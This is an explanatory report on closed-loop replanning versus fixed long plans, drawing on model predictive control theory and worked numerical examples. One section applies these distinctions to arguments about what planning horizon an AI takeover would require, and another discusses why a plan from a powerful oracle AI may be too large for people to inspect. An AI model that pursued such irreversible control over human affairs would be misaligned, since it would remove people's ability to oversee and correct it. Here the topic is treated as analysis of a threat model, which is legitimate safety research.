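# Closed-Loop Replanning versus Fixed Long Plans in Extended AI Undertakings

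## How does replanning differ from following a long fixed plan?

An agent pursuing a distant goal can work out its whole sequence of actions at the start and carry it out without revision. This is called a fixed plan, or open-loop plan. In closed-loop replanning, the agent instead plans a short way ahead, acts on the first part of that plan, observes what happened, and plans again toward the same goal. Engineers who design automatic controllers for chemical plants, aircraft and robots have studied this method for decades under the names receding-horizon control and model predictive control.

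In *Model Predictive Control*, Grüne (2009) credits the first formulation of the method to a 1963 article by A. I. Propoi, notes that others have often rediscovered it, and dates its industrial use from the mid-1970s. He cites a 2005 count of more than 9,000 industrial applications in Germany alone. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that chemical plants came first because engineers could write safety limits, such as a maximum temperature, directly into the calculation, and because the processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to finish one calculation before the next was due. Robots now repeat the same kind of calculation tens or hundreds of times a second.

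The choice between replanning and following a fixed plan has come up again with AI agents, which are language models run in a software loop that lets them take many actions in a row. It also matters to arguments about AI risk, because claims that AI systems could or could not seize power often depend on how far ahead those systems can plan.

### One project, run twice

Suppose a town wants to open a new clinic in twenty-four months, and the manager runs the project from a fixed plan. On the first day, the manager writes a calendar for all 104 weeks, with digging in weeks 3 to 8, foundations in week 9, steel delivery in week 14, and roofers in week 40. Everyone then follows the calendar without checking it against the site. In week 5 the excavator hits rock, and the digging will now end three weeks late. The concrete trucks still arrive in week 9, before the hole is finished, and the steel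 arrives in week 14, before the foundations can support it. Every entry in the calendar was sensible when the manager wrote it, but the later ones assumed that the digging would finish on time.

If the project is run by replanning instead, the manager walks the site every Monday and plans the next six weeks in detail, including which crews and deliveries she needs and in what order. She commits only to the first week. When the rock appears, she postpones the concrete work, brings the drainage work forward so the crew has something to do, and phones the steel supplier. The next Monday she discards the plan for the remaining five weeks and makes a new six-week plan. The opening date, the budget and the architect's drawings stay the same throughout.

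In practice, builders combine the two approaches. A manager who never looked more than six weeks ahead would order a lift that takes thirty weeks to arrive too late, unless a milestone chart showed when to order it. Control engineers use a terminal value for a similar purpose. It is an estimate of how good the position at the end of the planning window is for everything that comes later.

### The loop, step by step

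Grüne describes the calculation in three steps, and the controller closes the loop by observing the result. Suppose the controller has just measured the current state, x(0), which for the clinic would be the condition of the site and the order book.

1. Predict. With a model of how the state responds to actions, x(n+1) = f(x(n), u(n)), the controller works out where candidate sequences of N actions would lead.
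2. Optimize. It adds up a running cost ℓ(x(n), u(n)) over the N steps of each sequence and picks the sequence with the lowest total. A typical cost is ‖x − x*‖² + λ‖u‖², the squared distance from the target x* plus the squared effort, where λ sets how much effort counts.
3. Act. It carries out the first action of the winning sequence, u(0), and discards the rest.
4. Observe. It measures the new state, moves the window forward by one step and returns to the prediction.

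Planning all N actions is useful even though the controller discards N − 1 of them. It ensures that the controller chooses u(0) as the start of a good sequence, and not merely as the action with the best immediate result.

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" can mislead here, because both are used to describe model predictive control. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how software learns from rewards, calls the method "open loop planning" because the planner picks its future actions without knowing what the future states will be. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents it as a way to get closed-loop behavior by repeating open-loop optimization. Both descriptions are correct, since each Monday's six-week schedule is an open-loop plan and the observations between one Monday and the next close the loop.

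A planner of this kind can also be too pessimistic, because it makes each plan as if it will get no further observations. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that planning a single fixed trajectory can make the predicted uncertainty unrealistically large, since feedback will counteract much of the noise. The clinic's manager would make this mistake if she added up every delay that could occur in six weeks and booked slack for all of them, forgetting that she will be back on site in seven days.

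Still, simple plans with frequent observation can come very close to the best that any agent could do. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) studies problems with a fixed end, like the clinic's. The controller plans all the way to the deadline as if there were no noise, applies the first action, observes, and plans again over the time that remains. Under noise, this procedure falls short of the optimal policy by an amount of order ε⁴, where ε scales the noise, so halving the noise cuts the leading term of the shortfall by a factor of sixteen. The result holds for small noise and relies on the noise-free problem having a single best solution, so it offers no assurance where one large surprise can change everything. Within those limits, the plans can ignore uncertainty because repeated observation makes up for nearly all of the omission.

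### Fixed sequences, contingent plans and replanning

As a third option, the manager could write a contingent plan before breaking ground on the clinic, specifying what to do after every possible observation. The plan would have one branch for hitting rock in week 5, another for hitting groundwater, and another for hitting rock and the steel supplier then going bankrupt.

The three methods differ in what information an action can depend on. In a fixed sequence, each action depends only on the starting state and the time, which is how *Principles of Robot Autonomy* defines open-loop control. In a contingent plan, each action depends on everything the agent has observed so far, and the planner has worked out the response to each possible history in advance. A complete and well-chosen contingent plan never needs revising because it already contains every revision, so no replanner with the same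 information could do better.

Replanning also makes the action depend on what the agent has observed, but the agent works out a response only to the situation that has come about. The clinic's manager never decides how to deal with groundwater, because there wasn't any.

### What noise does to a fixed plan

A small model shows how badly a fixed sequence can do. Let x(t) be how far the project has strayed from its course at step t, and let

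x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The factor 1.1 means that an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% at each step, as when one late trade delays the trades after it. The agent's correction is u(t), and w(t) is a new disturbance, independent at every step, with mean zero and standard deviation s. All the figures that follow were calculated for this report from that equation.

An agent with a fixed plan chooses all its corrections at the start, so it can't respond to any disturbance. Each one stays in the system and grows. A disturbance from the first step is about 107 times its original size by step 50. Because the disturbances are independent, their variances add:

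s²(1 + 1.21 + 1.21² + … + 1.21⁴⁹) = s²(1.21⁵⁰ − 1)/0.21 ≈ 65,600s².

The square root gives a typical error of about 256s. An agent that observes x(t) at every step can set u(t) = −1.1x(t), which cancels the inherited deviation and leaves x(t+1) = w(t). Its typical error is s at step 50 and would still be s at step 5,000.

Most agents observe at intervals, not at every step. If an agent follows a fixed plan between observations, its typical error just before each new observation is as follows.

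| Steps between observations | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | s |
| 5 | 2.8s |
| 10 | 5.2s |
| 20 | 14.5s |
| 50 | 256s |

So a planner that checks the current state every five or ten steps keeps most of the benefit of replanning, and the damage comes from acting for very long stretches without checking.

The ratio of 256 to 1 is specific to this equation and shouldn't be applied to building sites. It depends heavily on the factor 1.1. With a factor of 1.0, old errors persist but don't grow, and the blind agent's error after 50 steps is only about 7.1s. With 0.9, old errors shrink, and the blind agent's error never exceeds about 2.3s. If there is no noise, the fixed plan is exact and observing adds nothing. The model's assumptions also favor the replanner, who sees the deviation perfectly and can cancel it in one step, whereas a real manager can't recover three lost weeks in a morning.

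Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar view of language-model agents in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks. They find that planning everything first suits settings predictable enough that the later steps still hold when the agent reaches them, though they concede that nobody has yet run a clean test of this rule. They also find that researchers have moved toward step-by-step methods as they have taken on less predictable settings.

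### Plans too large to write down

A contingent plan copes with noise as well as replanning does, but it has to be much larger. Suppose an inspection at each of 20 steps has three possible outcomes: ahead of schedule, on schedule or behind. There are 3²⁰ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion, and a complete plan needs a branch for each (calculated for this report). At one second per branch, the manager would finish writing in about 110 years. If she instead plans for every combination of outcomes over only the next three inspections, and replans after each one, she writes 27 branches per plan and at most 540 over the whole project, which takes nine minutes at the same rate. Control engineers call their version of the contingent plan a scenario tree. *Once upon a time step* (2023), a paper on controllers that must tolerate disturbances, notes that these trees grow exponentially with the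 length of the planning horizon.

The number of branches overstates the difficulty when many histories require the same response. The rule u(t) = −1.1x(t) is a complete contingent plan that covers every possible series of observations. It fits on one line because the present deviation is all that matters about the past. Where such a rule exists, there is no need to write out the tree or search again at each step. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, though, such formulas cover relatively simple settings, and calculating an optimal feedback rule can quickly become intractable even for systems of moderate size.

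Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has made a related argument about reasoning in general. He was commenting on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about asking an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Soares argued that in a large and chaotic world the full plan is too big to produce, which is a problem for the hope that people could inspect it before anyone acted on it. A full plan for a scientist running biological experiments, for example, would have to list each possible result of the first experiment, the follow-up to each result, the possible results of those follow-ups, and so on.

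A tree of plans covering every possible result would be hard to write as well as large. A surprising result often makes a scientist rethink her basic concepts, and whoever writes the tree has to do that rethinking in advance for every surprise that might occur, while the scientist does it only for the result she gets. Soares argued that a reasoner is in this sense a compressed plan, because an instruction to run the experiments and think about the results replaces the whole tree.

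He used chess as an example. No program can list at the start of a game the moves that will beat a strong player, because the list would need a branch for every reply. Instead, the program runs again after each of the opponent's moves and examines only the small part of the tree that the game has reached. Another commenter on the same dialogue suggested that a usable answer from an oracle would be "open with pawn to d4, observe the board position, then ask for another plan".

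Soares concluded that an oracle given a hard enough problem will either fail, return a plan with a reasoner running in real time inside it, or request a stream of observations and issue one action at a time. In the last two cases, people can't learn what will happen by reading a document beforehand, so they would have to trust the reasoner.

The argument is convincing where the world can respond in many ways that each need a different answer. It doesn't show that every hard goal is like this, and Soares allowed that very fast trial and error might find a cure for cancer. Chess also has partial shortcuts, such as general principles of play and lines that leave the opponent little choice, but they are fragile. If each of an opponent's 30 replies has an independent 95% chance of matching a script, the script will hold for the whole game about 21% of the time (calculated for this report).

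In *dxu's shortform*, a thread of short forum posts, dxu later connects Soares's argument to goals. dxu observes that as the shortest route to an outcome gets longer, the possible routes become far more numerous and complex, until the practical way to constrain them is to describe the outcome. The reasoner then has to turn that description into actions. The clinic manager's actions differ every week, but the same short specification (open by this date, at this cost, to these drawings) applies on all hundred-odd Mondays.

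Soares's argument is about when an agent makes its choices, not how far ahead it looks when making them. For example, a chess program that runs again after every move may search three moves ahead or thirty.

### Five things that "horizon" can mean

Much of the confusion about long-term planning in AI comes from using one word for quantities that can vary separately, five of which matter here.

| Term | Definition | In the clinic project |
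|---|---|---|
| Planning window | How far ahead the agent works out consequences each time it plans | Six weeks |
| Commitment interval | How long the agent acts on one plan before it plans again | One week |
| Goal reach | How far into the future lie the outcomes the agent cares about | Opening day, or decades of use after it |
| Goal persistence | How long the agent, or the system around it, keeps pursuing the same goal through replans, interruptions and loss of context | Twenty-four months |
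| Task horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | The longest job that the manager could hand to an AI assistant with even odds of success |

Control engineers routinely separate the planning window from the commitment interval. *Moment-Driven Predictive Control of Mean-Field Collective Dynamics* (2021), for instance, describes a controller that optimizes over a prediction horizon and carries out the result over a shorter control horizon. If the clinic's manager drew up a complete schedule to opening day every Monday and followed it for a week, her window would start at two years and her commitment interval would be one week. The commitment interval can't be longer than the window, because nobody can act on a plan past the point where it ends. In the fixed calendar, both are 104 weeks.

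Goal reach can be far longer than the planning window, or shorter. The manager may care whether the clinic serves the town for forty years, and choose durable pipes by a rule of thumb, but work out consequences only six weeks ahead. A consultant who forecasts the project's costs over the full two years only because he wants his invoice approved on Friday has a long planning window and a goal reach of a few days.

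Persistence, or how long a goal guides a project, can differ from reach, or how far ahead an agent aims, because the goal may be held outside the agent. Suppose each foreman cares only about that day's sign-off and leaves after a month. The project can still head for the same opening day for two years, because the contract, the drawings and the Monday meeting carry the goal from one foreman to the next. If the manager wants the clinic to stand for forty years but resigns in month three, and her successor turns the site into a car park, her goal has guided the project for only three months.

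Unlike the others, task horizon measures what a system can accomplish and doesn't directly measure how the system plans or what it cares about. Chen and colleagues call this quantity autonomy time, or time horizon, and use "a task's horizon" to mean the number of successive decisions a task requires, whoever attempts it. The research organization METR publishes the best-known measurements of autonomy time. An AI assistant that can manage only one-hour jobs could work on the clinic for two years if someone split the work into one-hour pieces and checked each one. Another system might complete a month of skilled human work in an afternoon and then stop. Its task horizon would be a month, though it had pursued the goal for only a few hours.

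### Which horizon would a takeover need?

A takeover means an AI system, or several together, gaining control over human affairs that people can no longer reverse. People sometimes argue that a system would need a long horizon to attempt one, and offer this as a reason for alarm or reassurance, depending on how far they think AI has come. The claim changes with each of the five meanings of "long horizon". If it refers to the planning window, the claim is that the system must work out its moves years ahead. If it refers to goal reach, the system must care about outcomes distant enough for power to be worth having. If it refers to goal persistence, the system, or something around it, must keep the same aim through restarts and lost memory. If it refers to task horizon, the system must be able to finish very long pieces of work without help.

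On the fifth reading, the system would have to follow one plan for years without adjusting it. The noise calculation counts against only this reading, which hardly anyone would defend. The observation that long plans fail when events don't go as expected applies to the 104-week calendar, but it gives no reason to doubt a system that works like the manager with her Monday walks, who plans six weeks at a time toward an opening day two years away. Working on a task for weeks or months also doesn't show that a system cares about anything beyond the end of the task.

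## How can a short planning window reach a distant goal?

The clinic's manager can open the building on time with six-week plans because she judges each plan partly by how it will leave the site, such as whether the walls will be ready for the roofers. Control engineers call this judgment the terminal value. With a good enough terminal value, a controller that plans only one step ahead can act exactly as it would if it planned infinitely far ahead.

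### The finite-window problem

With a terminal value F added to the running costs ℓ, the controller chooses its N actions at each replan to minimize

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N)).

The formula adds up costs, so a low F means a good position. Engineers usually call F a "terminal cost". Setting F to zero is the same as assuming that nothing after the window matters.

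Let V∞(x) be the lowest total cost that any controller could achieve from state x over an unlimited future. It satisfies Bellman's optimality principle:

V∞(x) = the minimum over u of { ℓ(x, u) + V∞(f(x, u)) }.

The best total cost from any state, V∞, equals the cost of the best first step plus the best total cost from the state that step leads to. Grüne and Rantzer (2007) point out in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers* that a controller given V∞ can therefore find the optimal action by comparing only its immediate options. For most complicated systems nobody can calculate V∞, so a designer has to use a rough estimate, F, of the cost remaining after the planning window, a longer window, or both.

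### A worked example

One example is the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with a running cost of x² + 3u² per step. The state x is the distance from the target, and it doubles at every step unless the controller applies a push, u, against it. A push adds three times as much to the running cost as a deviation of the same size. There is no noise and, at first, no terminal value. The figures for this example are this report's own calculations.

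Suppose the controller counts only one future state. Starting from x = 1, it minimizes 3u² + (2 + u)², leaving out the cost of the current state because it can't change it. The minimum is at u = −0.5, which takes the state to 1.5. Cancelling the deviation completely would add 12 to the control cost and remove only 4 from the state cost, so a small correction is optimal within this window. The next step is the same problem on a larger scale, so the state again grows by half. After ten steps the state is about 58, and the total cost rises without limit.

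A controller that counts two future states includes the cost that a deviation left at the next step will add at the step after. Over those two states, the minimum cost of a deviation x is 4x², which is x² for the state itself plus 3x² for a weak push and the state that follows it. Starting from a deviation of 1, the controller therefore minimizes 3u² + 4(2 + u)², which gives u = −8/7 and a next state of 6/7, or about 0.857. Repeating this at every step brings the state to the target, at a total cost of 18.5x² for a starting deviation of x.

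Each additional state in the window raises the weight the plan puts on the next state. If that weight is p, the controller moves the state from x to 6x/(3 + p), and adding one more state to the window changes the weight to 1 + 12p/(3 + p).

| Future states counted | Weight on the next state | Next state | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5x | No limit |
| 2 | 4 | 0.857x | 18.5x² |
| 3 | 7.86 | 0.553x | 10.49x² |
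| 4 | 9.68 | 0.473x | 10.30x² |
| Unlimited | 10.29 | 0.451x | 10.29x² |

With a window of two future states, the cost is 80% above the optimum. With three it is 1.9% above, and with four it is less than 0.1% above. Each state after that cuts the remaining excess by a factor of about 24. So the controller needs a certain minimum window to work at all, but soon after that, lengthening the window barely reduces the cost.

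This rapid improvement also occurs beyond the example. Veldman and Zuazua (2022), in *Local Stability and Convergence of Unconstrained Model Predictive Control*, study linear systems with quadratic costs, where the controller has an exact model and can both steer every part of the state and detect it through the running cost. They prove that the excess cost shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−4μ(T−τ)), where T is the planning window, τ is the commitment interval, and μ is the rate at which the best possible controller would bring the system to its target. The formula depends on T − τ because a controller that follows one plan for longer has less of its planning window left when it replans.

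### One step of foresight with the right terminal value

The controller that counts one future state diverges, but adding one number, the weight in the terminal value F(x) = 10.29x², corrects this without lengthening the window. The controller then minimizes 3u² + 10.29(2x + u)², picks u = −1.549x, and moves to 0.451x. Unlimited foresight produces the same decision from every starting state. The match is exact if the weight is 5 + 2√7, which rounds to 10.29.

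Finding that number took long-range calculation. It is the limit of the weights in the table, so one way to find it is to plan over longer and longer windows until the weight stops changing. But someone can do this calculation once, before the controller starts, and the controller can reuse the result at every step. The window can be short if the terminal value already includes the long-range information.

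The weight doesn't have to estimate the future cost accurately, either. In this example, any weight above 3 brings the state to the target. A weight of 8 gives a total cost of 10.46x² and a weight of 20 gives 10.81x², both within about 5% of the optimum. An infinite weight forces the next state to zero and costs 13x², which is 26% above the optimum. Overestimating the future cost makes the controller apply more effort than is optimal, while the state never reaches the target if the estimate is far too low.

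Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne (2021), in *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (nonlinear model predictive control), find the same pattern for a broad class of nonlinear systems. A suitable terminal value can make a shorter window sufficient, and one that is too large can worsen performance. They also analyze a practical way to get a terminal value, which they call a finite-tail cost. The designer takes a simple rule that is known to work, calculates the total cost of following it for a number of steps after the window ends, and uses that as F.

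In the worked example, one simple rule is to cancel the whole deviation at once with u = −2x, which costs 13x². If the one-step controller uses 13x² as its terminal value, its actual cost is 10.38x², only 0.9% above the optimum. The rule's cost is a good enough estimate of the cost after the window, although the rule itself controls the system poorly. The clinic's manager can compare two six-week plans in the same way, by estimating the cost of the rest of the job as if an ordinary contractor would finish it by ordinary methods, even though she expects to do better.

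### Bounding the cost of a short window

For a one-dimensional example it is easy to calculate the optimum and compare. For a real system it usually isn't, and Grüne and Rantzer supply a way to bound the loss without knowing the optimal policy. Let V be the cost that the controller predicts for its window each time it plans, and let μ(x) be the action it takes in state x. Their relaxed dynamic programming inequality requires that, for some α between 0 and 1 and for every state,

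V(x) ≥ V(f(x, μ(x))) + α ℓ(x, μ(x)).

This compares the cost incurred at each step with the resulting fall in predicted cost. If the two are equal, α is 1. If the step's cost is 10 and the predicted cost falls by only 6, α is 0.6 at that step.

The bound follows by adding up the inequality over all the steps. The successive falls in V can't add up to more than its starting value, because V is never negative. So α times everything the controller ever pays is at most V(x) at the start. Without a terminal value, V covers only part of the future, so it can't exceed the optimal total V∞(x). Dividing by α gives

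total cost ≤ V∞(x) / α.

An α of 0.5 therefore guarantees that replanning costs at most twice the optimum, and an α of 0.9 guarantees at most 11% more than the optimum. In the worked example, the controller that counts two future states has an α of 0.42, which guarantees a cost of at most 2.36 times the optimum, and its true cost is 1.80 times the optimum. With three future states, α is 0.92, the guaranteed limit is 1.08 and the true figure is 1.02. With four, α is 0.987, the limit is 1.014 and the true figure is 1.0008. The controller that counts only one future state has no guarantee, because its predicted cost rises from step to step and no positive α exists, and it does fail.

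To use the inequality without solving for V, an engineer needs some other information about the system. Grüne, in *NMPC without terminal constraints*, a survey of such results, uses a number γ with the property that, from any state, the lowest cost over a window of any length is at most γ times the smallest running cost possible in that state. A small γ means that the controller can clear up trouble cheaply compared with what the trouble costs now. Replanning is then certain to reach the target if

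N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1)).

For large γ the required window grows roughly like γ ln γ.

These guarantees are very conservative. In the worked example, γ is 10.29 and the formula gives N = 24, which means counting 23 future states when two are enough. Grüne and Rantzer's original bound is also conservative for a closely related example with a cost of x² + u². It gives N = 16 to come within 10% of the optimum and N = 23 to come within 1%, while direct calculation for this report gives N = 3 and N = 4. Grüne and Rantzer don't claim that their figures are tight.

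Grüne's formula is conservative because it uses only γ. He reports that no formula based on γ alone can guarantee a shorter window, since for every shorter window there is some system with the same γ on which replanning fails. A long guaranteed window may therefore reflect how little the designer knows about a task, rather than a need for long foresight.

### Two ways to guarantee stability

Control engineers call a controller stable if it brings the state to its target and keeps small deviations small along the way. The two main ways to guarantee this with a finite planning window are to constrain where each plan ends and to make the window long enough.

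The conditions on the end of the plan concern the terminal value. From any state in which a plan may end, the controller must have some action u that satisfies

F(f(x, u)) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u).

The controller must be able to lower the terminal value by at least as much as the action costs. A terminal value function with this property is called a control Lyapunov function, and it guarantees that the controller can achieve the predicted future cost. In the worked example, px² has this property only when p is at least 10.29, although smaller weights down to 3 also work. Grüne and Rantzer prove that with such a terminal value, the total cost exceeds the optimum by no more than the largest gap between F and V∞.

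Finding F is difficult. For a nonlinear system, engineers can often construct a valid F only near the target. They must then add a terminal constraint, which forces every plan to end inside the region where F is valid. If the target is far away and the window is short, there may be no plan that meets this constraint.

The alternative is to have no terminal constraint and lengthen the window until replanning works without one. This requires a running cost that rises with distance from the target, and a bound like γ on the cost of getting there. Grüne demonstrates this approach with a simulated swarm of 64 agents moving in a plane. The agents must avoid colliding and pass three round obstacles to reach a target three units away. Each agent's speed is at most one unit per second, so the journey takes at least three seconds. The controller plans only 0.12 seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.02 seconds,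 and the swarm still reaches the target.

In that simulation, it is mainly the running cost that guides the agents to the distant target. It measures each agent's distance from the target, so even when a plan covers only a twenty-fifth of the journey, making progress gives it a lower cost than delaying. The controller also multiplies the cost of the last state in the window by 20, which serves as a crude terminal value. A terminal constraint would have been much harder to use, because a plan of 0.12 seconds can't end near the target.

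Lengthening the window slightly doesn't always help, so a successful test at one length doesn't show that longer windows will work. Köhler and colleagues simulate a chain of six masses joined by springs and dampers, with a controller that pushes on the last mass to bring the first one to rest. The chain would settle on its own. But with one choice of cost function, the controller makes it unstable at a window length of N = 2, stabilizes it at N = 3, and makes it unstable again at N = 4 and N = 5.

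A longer commitment interval can also have theoretical advantages. According to Grüne, if the controller carries out the first half of each plan before replanning, the window needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to γ, more slowly than if it replanned after every step. That analysis assumes a perfect model. Veldman and Zuazua allow the real system to differ from the model and find that a shorter commitment interval reduces the influence of the errors.

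### How simple can a terminal value be?

For some problems, no planning window is long enough. Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, discuss the same doubling system, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), but with a running cost of u² alone. This cost penalizes control input but not distance from the target, so the optimal plan is to do nothing, whether the window is five steps or five thousand, and the state keeps doubling.

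A terminal value of ax² fixes this for any positive a, however small, if the window is long enough. With a = 0.01, for instance, five steps are enough but four are too few (calculated for this report). An uncorrected deviation grows 32-fold over five steps and its square grows about 1,000-fold, so even a tiny coefficient makes it worth pushing now.

Grüne and Zanon prove a general version for nonlinear systems, under some technical conditions. They need no terminal constraint, and their terminal value doesn't have to be a control Lyapunov function. Roughly, the penalty for ending a plan far from the target has to outweigh whatever the plan could gain by drifting there. If the penalty is large enough far from the target but inaccurate close to it, the controller settles near the target, and gets closer as the planning window grows. If the penalty is also accurate at the target, the controller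 can converge to it exactly.

One test uses the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + x(k)³ + 1 + u(k), again with a cost of u² alone. The best resting point is at about −0.68. With no terminal value, the system is unstable. With the terminal value 2x², whose minimum is at 0 rather than −0.68, a window of three steps brings the state close to −0.68 and a window of five brings it closer. With a terminal value that has the correct slope at −0.68, the state converges exactly using a window of only three steps. So a designer who knows roughly which direction is worse, and penalizes it steeply enough, can often do without an accurate description of the distant future.

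### Plans that end badly but start well

Without a terminal value, a finite plan tends to go wrong near its end, because the calculation gives no value to whatever is left over. Grüne (2016), in *Approximation properties of receding horizon optimal control*, shows this with a standard model of economic growth. An economy with capital x produces 5x^0.34 in each period and divides the output between consumption and the next period's capital. Every finite plan runs the capital down to the lowest permitted level by the end of the window, because capital left over then adds nothing to consumption within the window.

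A planner that carried out its whole plan would ruin the economy by using everything up at the end of the window. A replanner never reaches that point, because the window moves forward each time it replans. Its capital settles near 2.23, the best level to hold permanently, and gets closer to that level with longer windows. Very short windows still do some damage. A planner that looks only one period ahead keeps its capital at about 1.46 (calculated for this report).

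Replanning works here because of what economists and control theorists call the turnpike property. The best long plans spend most of their time close to one steady state, wherever they start and however they end. A short plan therefore begins much like a very long one. Grüne gives three conditions that ensure this. Staying away from the best steady state must add a penalty at every step, the controller must be able to reach that state from anywhere with a limited total penalty, and near it the controller must be able to steer in any direction.

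Even then, the result is weaker for general costs like these than for costs that measure distance from a target. Each step may add a small error δ(N), which shrinks as the window grows, and over M steps these errors can total M × δ(N). Grüne notes that the factor M cannot be removed in general. The average loss per step stays small, but a replanner that loses 0.01 per step loses 10 over a thousand steps.

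### When the model comes from little data

All of these results compare short windows with a planner that has unlimited foresight and a perfect model, which a short window can at best match. But when the agent has to learn its model from experience, planning over a shorter horizon can give better results than planning over the true one.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate from a limited number of observations how the world responds to each action. The paper shortens the agents' planning horizon by lowering the discount factor, which sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and 0.9 gives roughly 10.

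Their explanation is overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits the accidents of a small sample. A longer horizon enlarges the set of policies that could turn out to be optimal, so the planner has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data. A shorter horizon ignores some real long-term consequences but makes this mistake less likely. As more data improves the model, the best planning horizon moves closer to the true one.

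A simple calculation, made for this report, illustrates the effect. Suppose one plan is worth 1 and the planner knows it. Every rival plan is really worth 0, but the planner's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one rival looks better than the good plan is 16% with one rival and 82% with ten. Four times as much data would typically halve the errors, reducing the chance with ten rivals to 21%.

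The number of possible plans rises steeply with their length, so a planner with a poor model has good reason to limit how far ahead it searches. Replanning more often does not solve the problem, because an agent that keeps using the same faulty model can choose the same bad plan every time. Observations correct the agent's estimate of its current state, but it must learn to correct its model of how the world works.

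A shorter window also relies more on the terminal value, which can be wrong too. The sensible length depends on whether the terminal value or the simulation of the steps before it is more reliable. A manager who has built twenty clinics may judge a half-finished site better than she can simulate the next six months. The opposite may be true for a manager working from good engineering drawings on an unfamiliar kind of building.

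### What carries over to open-ended goals

The mathematics assumes a known cost function, a good model, and a system the controller can steer. Open-ended goals, such as building a company or curing a disease, often lack all three.

No amount of planning helps if the controller cannot steer the system to the target. Suppose the controller in the worked example can push with a force of at most 1. From x = 0.9 it can still get back to the target. From x = 1.1, even its strongest push lets the state grow to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, and no choice of window or terminal value will bring it back. Köhler and colleagues note that conditions which must hold from every starting point tend to be too restrictive for unstable systems and for systems with hard limits on the state. Relaxing these conditions gives guarantees that apply only inside some region around the target, and the region's size depends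 on the window length.

In the worked example, the weight of 10.29 follows from the equation, but a company has no known cost function from which to calculate V∞. Its managers rely instead on substitutes such as cash in hand, market share or the quality of the staff, which earlier experience suggests are good to have. These can serve as a terminal value, as a chess program's score for an unfinished position does. But no theorem guarantees that maximizing them a few steps at a time leads to the distant goal, and they are most likely to mislead in situations unlike those the experience came from.

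The division of labor does carry over, so an agent can pursue a distant goal with short plans if it has some other way to identify promising intermediate positions. The worked example suggests that this guidance can be quite rough. A short planning window is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't reach distant goals. Judging what it can do also requires knowing how it evaluates the positions where its plans end.

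Grüne and Rantzer's inequality can also serve as a practical check, because it only has to hold along the path the controller actually takes. Suppose the clinic's manager starts with an estimate of £4 million to finish, and every month the estimate falls by at least 80% of what she has spent that month. Then she can't spend more than £5 million in total, even if the original estimate was poor. If each week before opening costs at least £25,000, the project must also end within 200 weeks. The manager can't know in advance that the estimate will keep falling at that rate. But if she spends £200,000 in a month and the estimate falls by only £20,000, she learns long before the two years are up that her short plans aren't bringing the opening much closer.

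## When does a short planning window fail?

A short planning window can fail when the payoff lies beyond the window, some steps can't be undone, the planner ignores what might go wrong, or someone is working against the planner. A longer window fixes some of these failures, but others need a different solution.

### Costs now, payoff later

Suppose a project gives a reward of −1 in each of its first three steps and +10 in the fourth, and nobody can pause it once it has started. Its total reward is 7. An agent with a three-step window and no terminal value counts only the three losses, so it values starting at −3 and doing nothing at 0. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the agent never starts, however often it replans. With a four-step window, it also counts the +10 and starts at once.

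A terminal value can substitute for looking ahead to the fourth step. Suppose the agent keeps its three-step window but assigns a value of 10 to a project on which it has incurred all three costs, and 0 to anything less advanced. Starting now is then worth −3 + 10 = 7. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate, because any value above 3 makes the agent start the project. The clinic's manager makes this kind of judgment when she pays for foundations, which are expensive and have no use until the clinic is built.

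### The project that always starts tomorrow

An exact terminal value can make things worse. If the agent doesn't discount, meaning that it counts later gains and costs in full, an unstarted project is worth 7 and a project with one cost already incurred is worth 8. Starting now gives −1 + 8 = 7, and waiting one step gives 0 + 7 = 7. An agent that breaks ties by waiting will face the same tie at every step, so it will never start and will collect 0, even though it expects a total of 7 each time it plans.

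Lengthening the window can cause the same problem. With a five-step window and no terminal value, starting now and starting one step later are both worth 7, because the payoff falls inside the window either way. The four-step planner avoided this only because a later start would have put the payoff outside its window.

Grüne and Rantzer's inequality, which compares each step's cost with the fall in predicted cost, doesn't rule out this failure. Waiting costs nothing and leaves the predicted cost at −7, so it satisfies the inequality exactly. But their bound also requires a nonnegative predicted cost, so it doesn't apply to a profitable project, whose cost is negative.

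A small penalty for delay breaks the tie. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, starting now is worth 6.73 and starting one step later is worth 6.67. But an agent that overestimates the value of an unstarted project by slightly more than 1% will still wait every time. A deadline is more reliable, because even an agent that waits whenever it can will start at the last permitted step. Following each plan for longer before replanning also works. If the agent plans to wait one step and then start, it will start on the second step as long as it doesn't replan before then. In this example, where there is no noise to correct, following a plan for longer works better than replanning at every step.

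Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes a stronger form of postponement. He considers a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and may reconsider the division later. If the weight this person gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, he will generally abandon his earlier plan even when nothing unexpected happens. He follows the opening of one plan, then the opening of the next, and so on. The exception is a person who discounts at a constant rate. For him the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so he confirms his old plan each time he reconsiders it.

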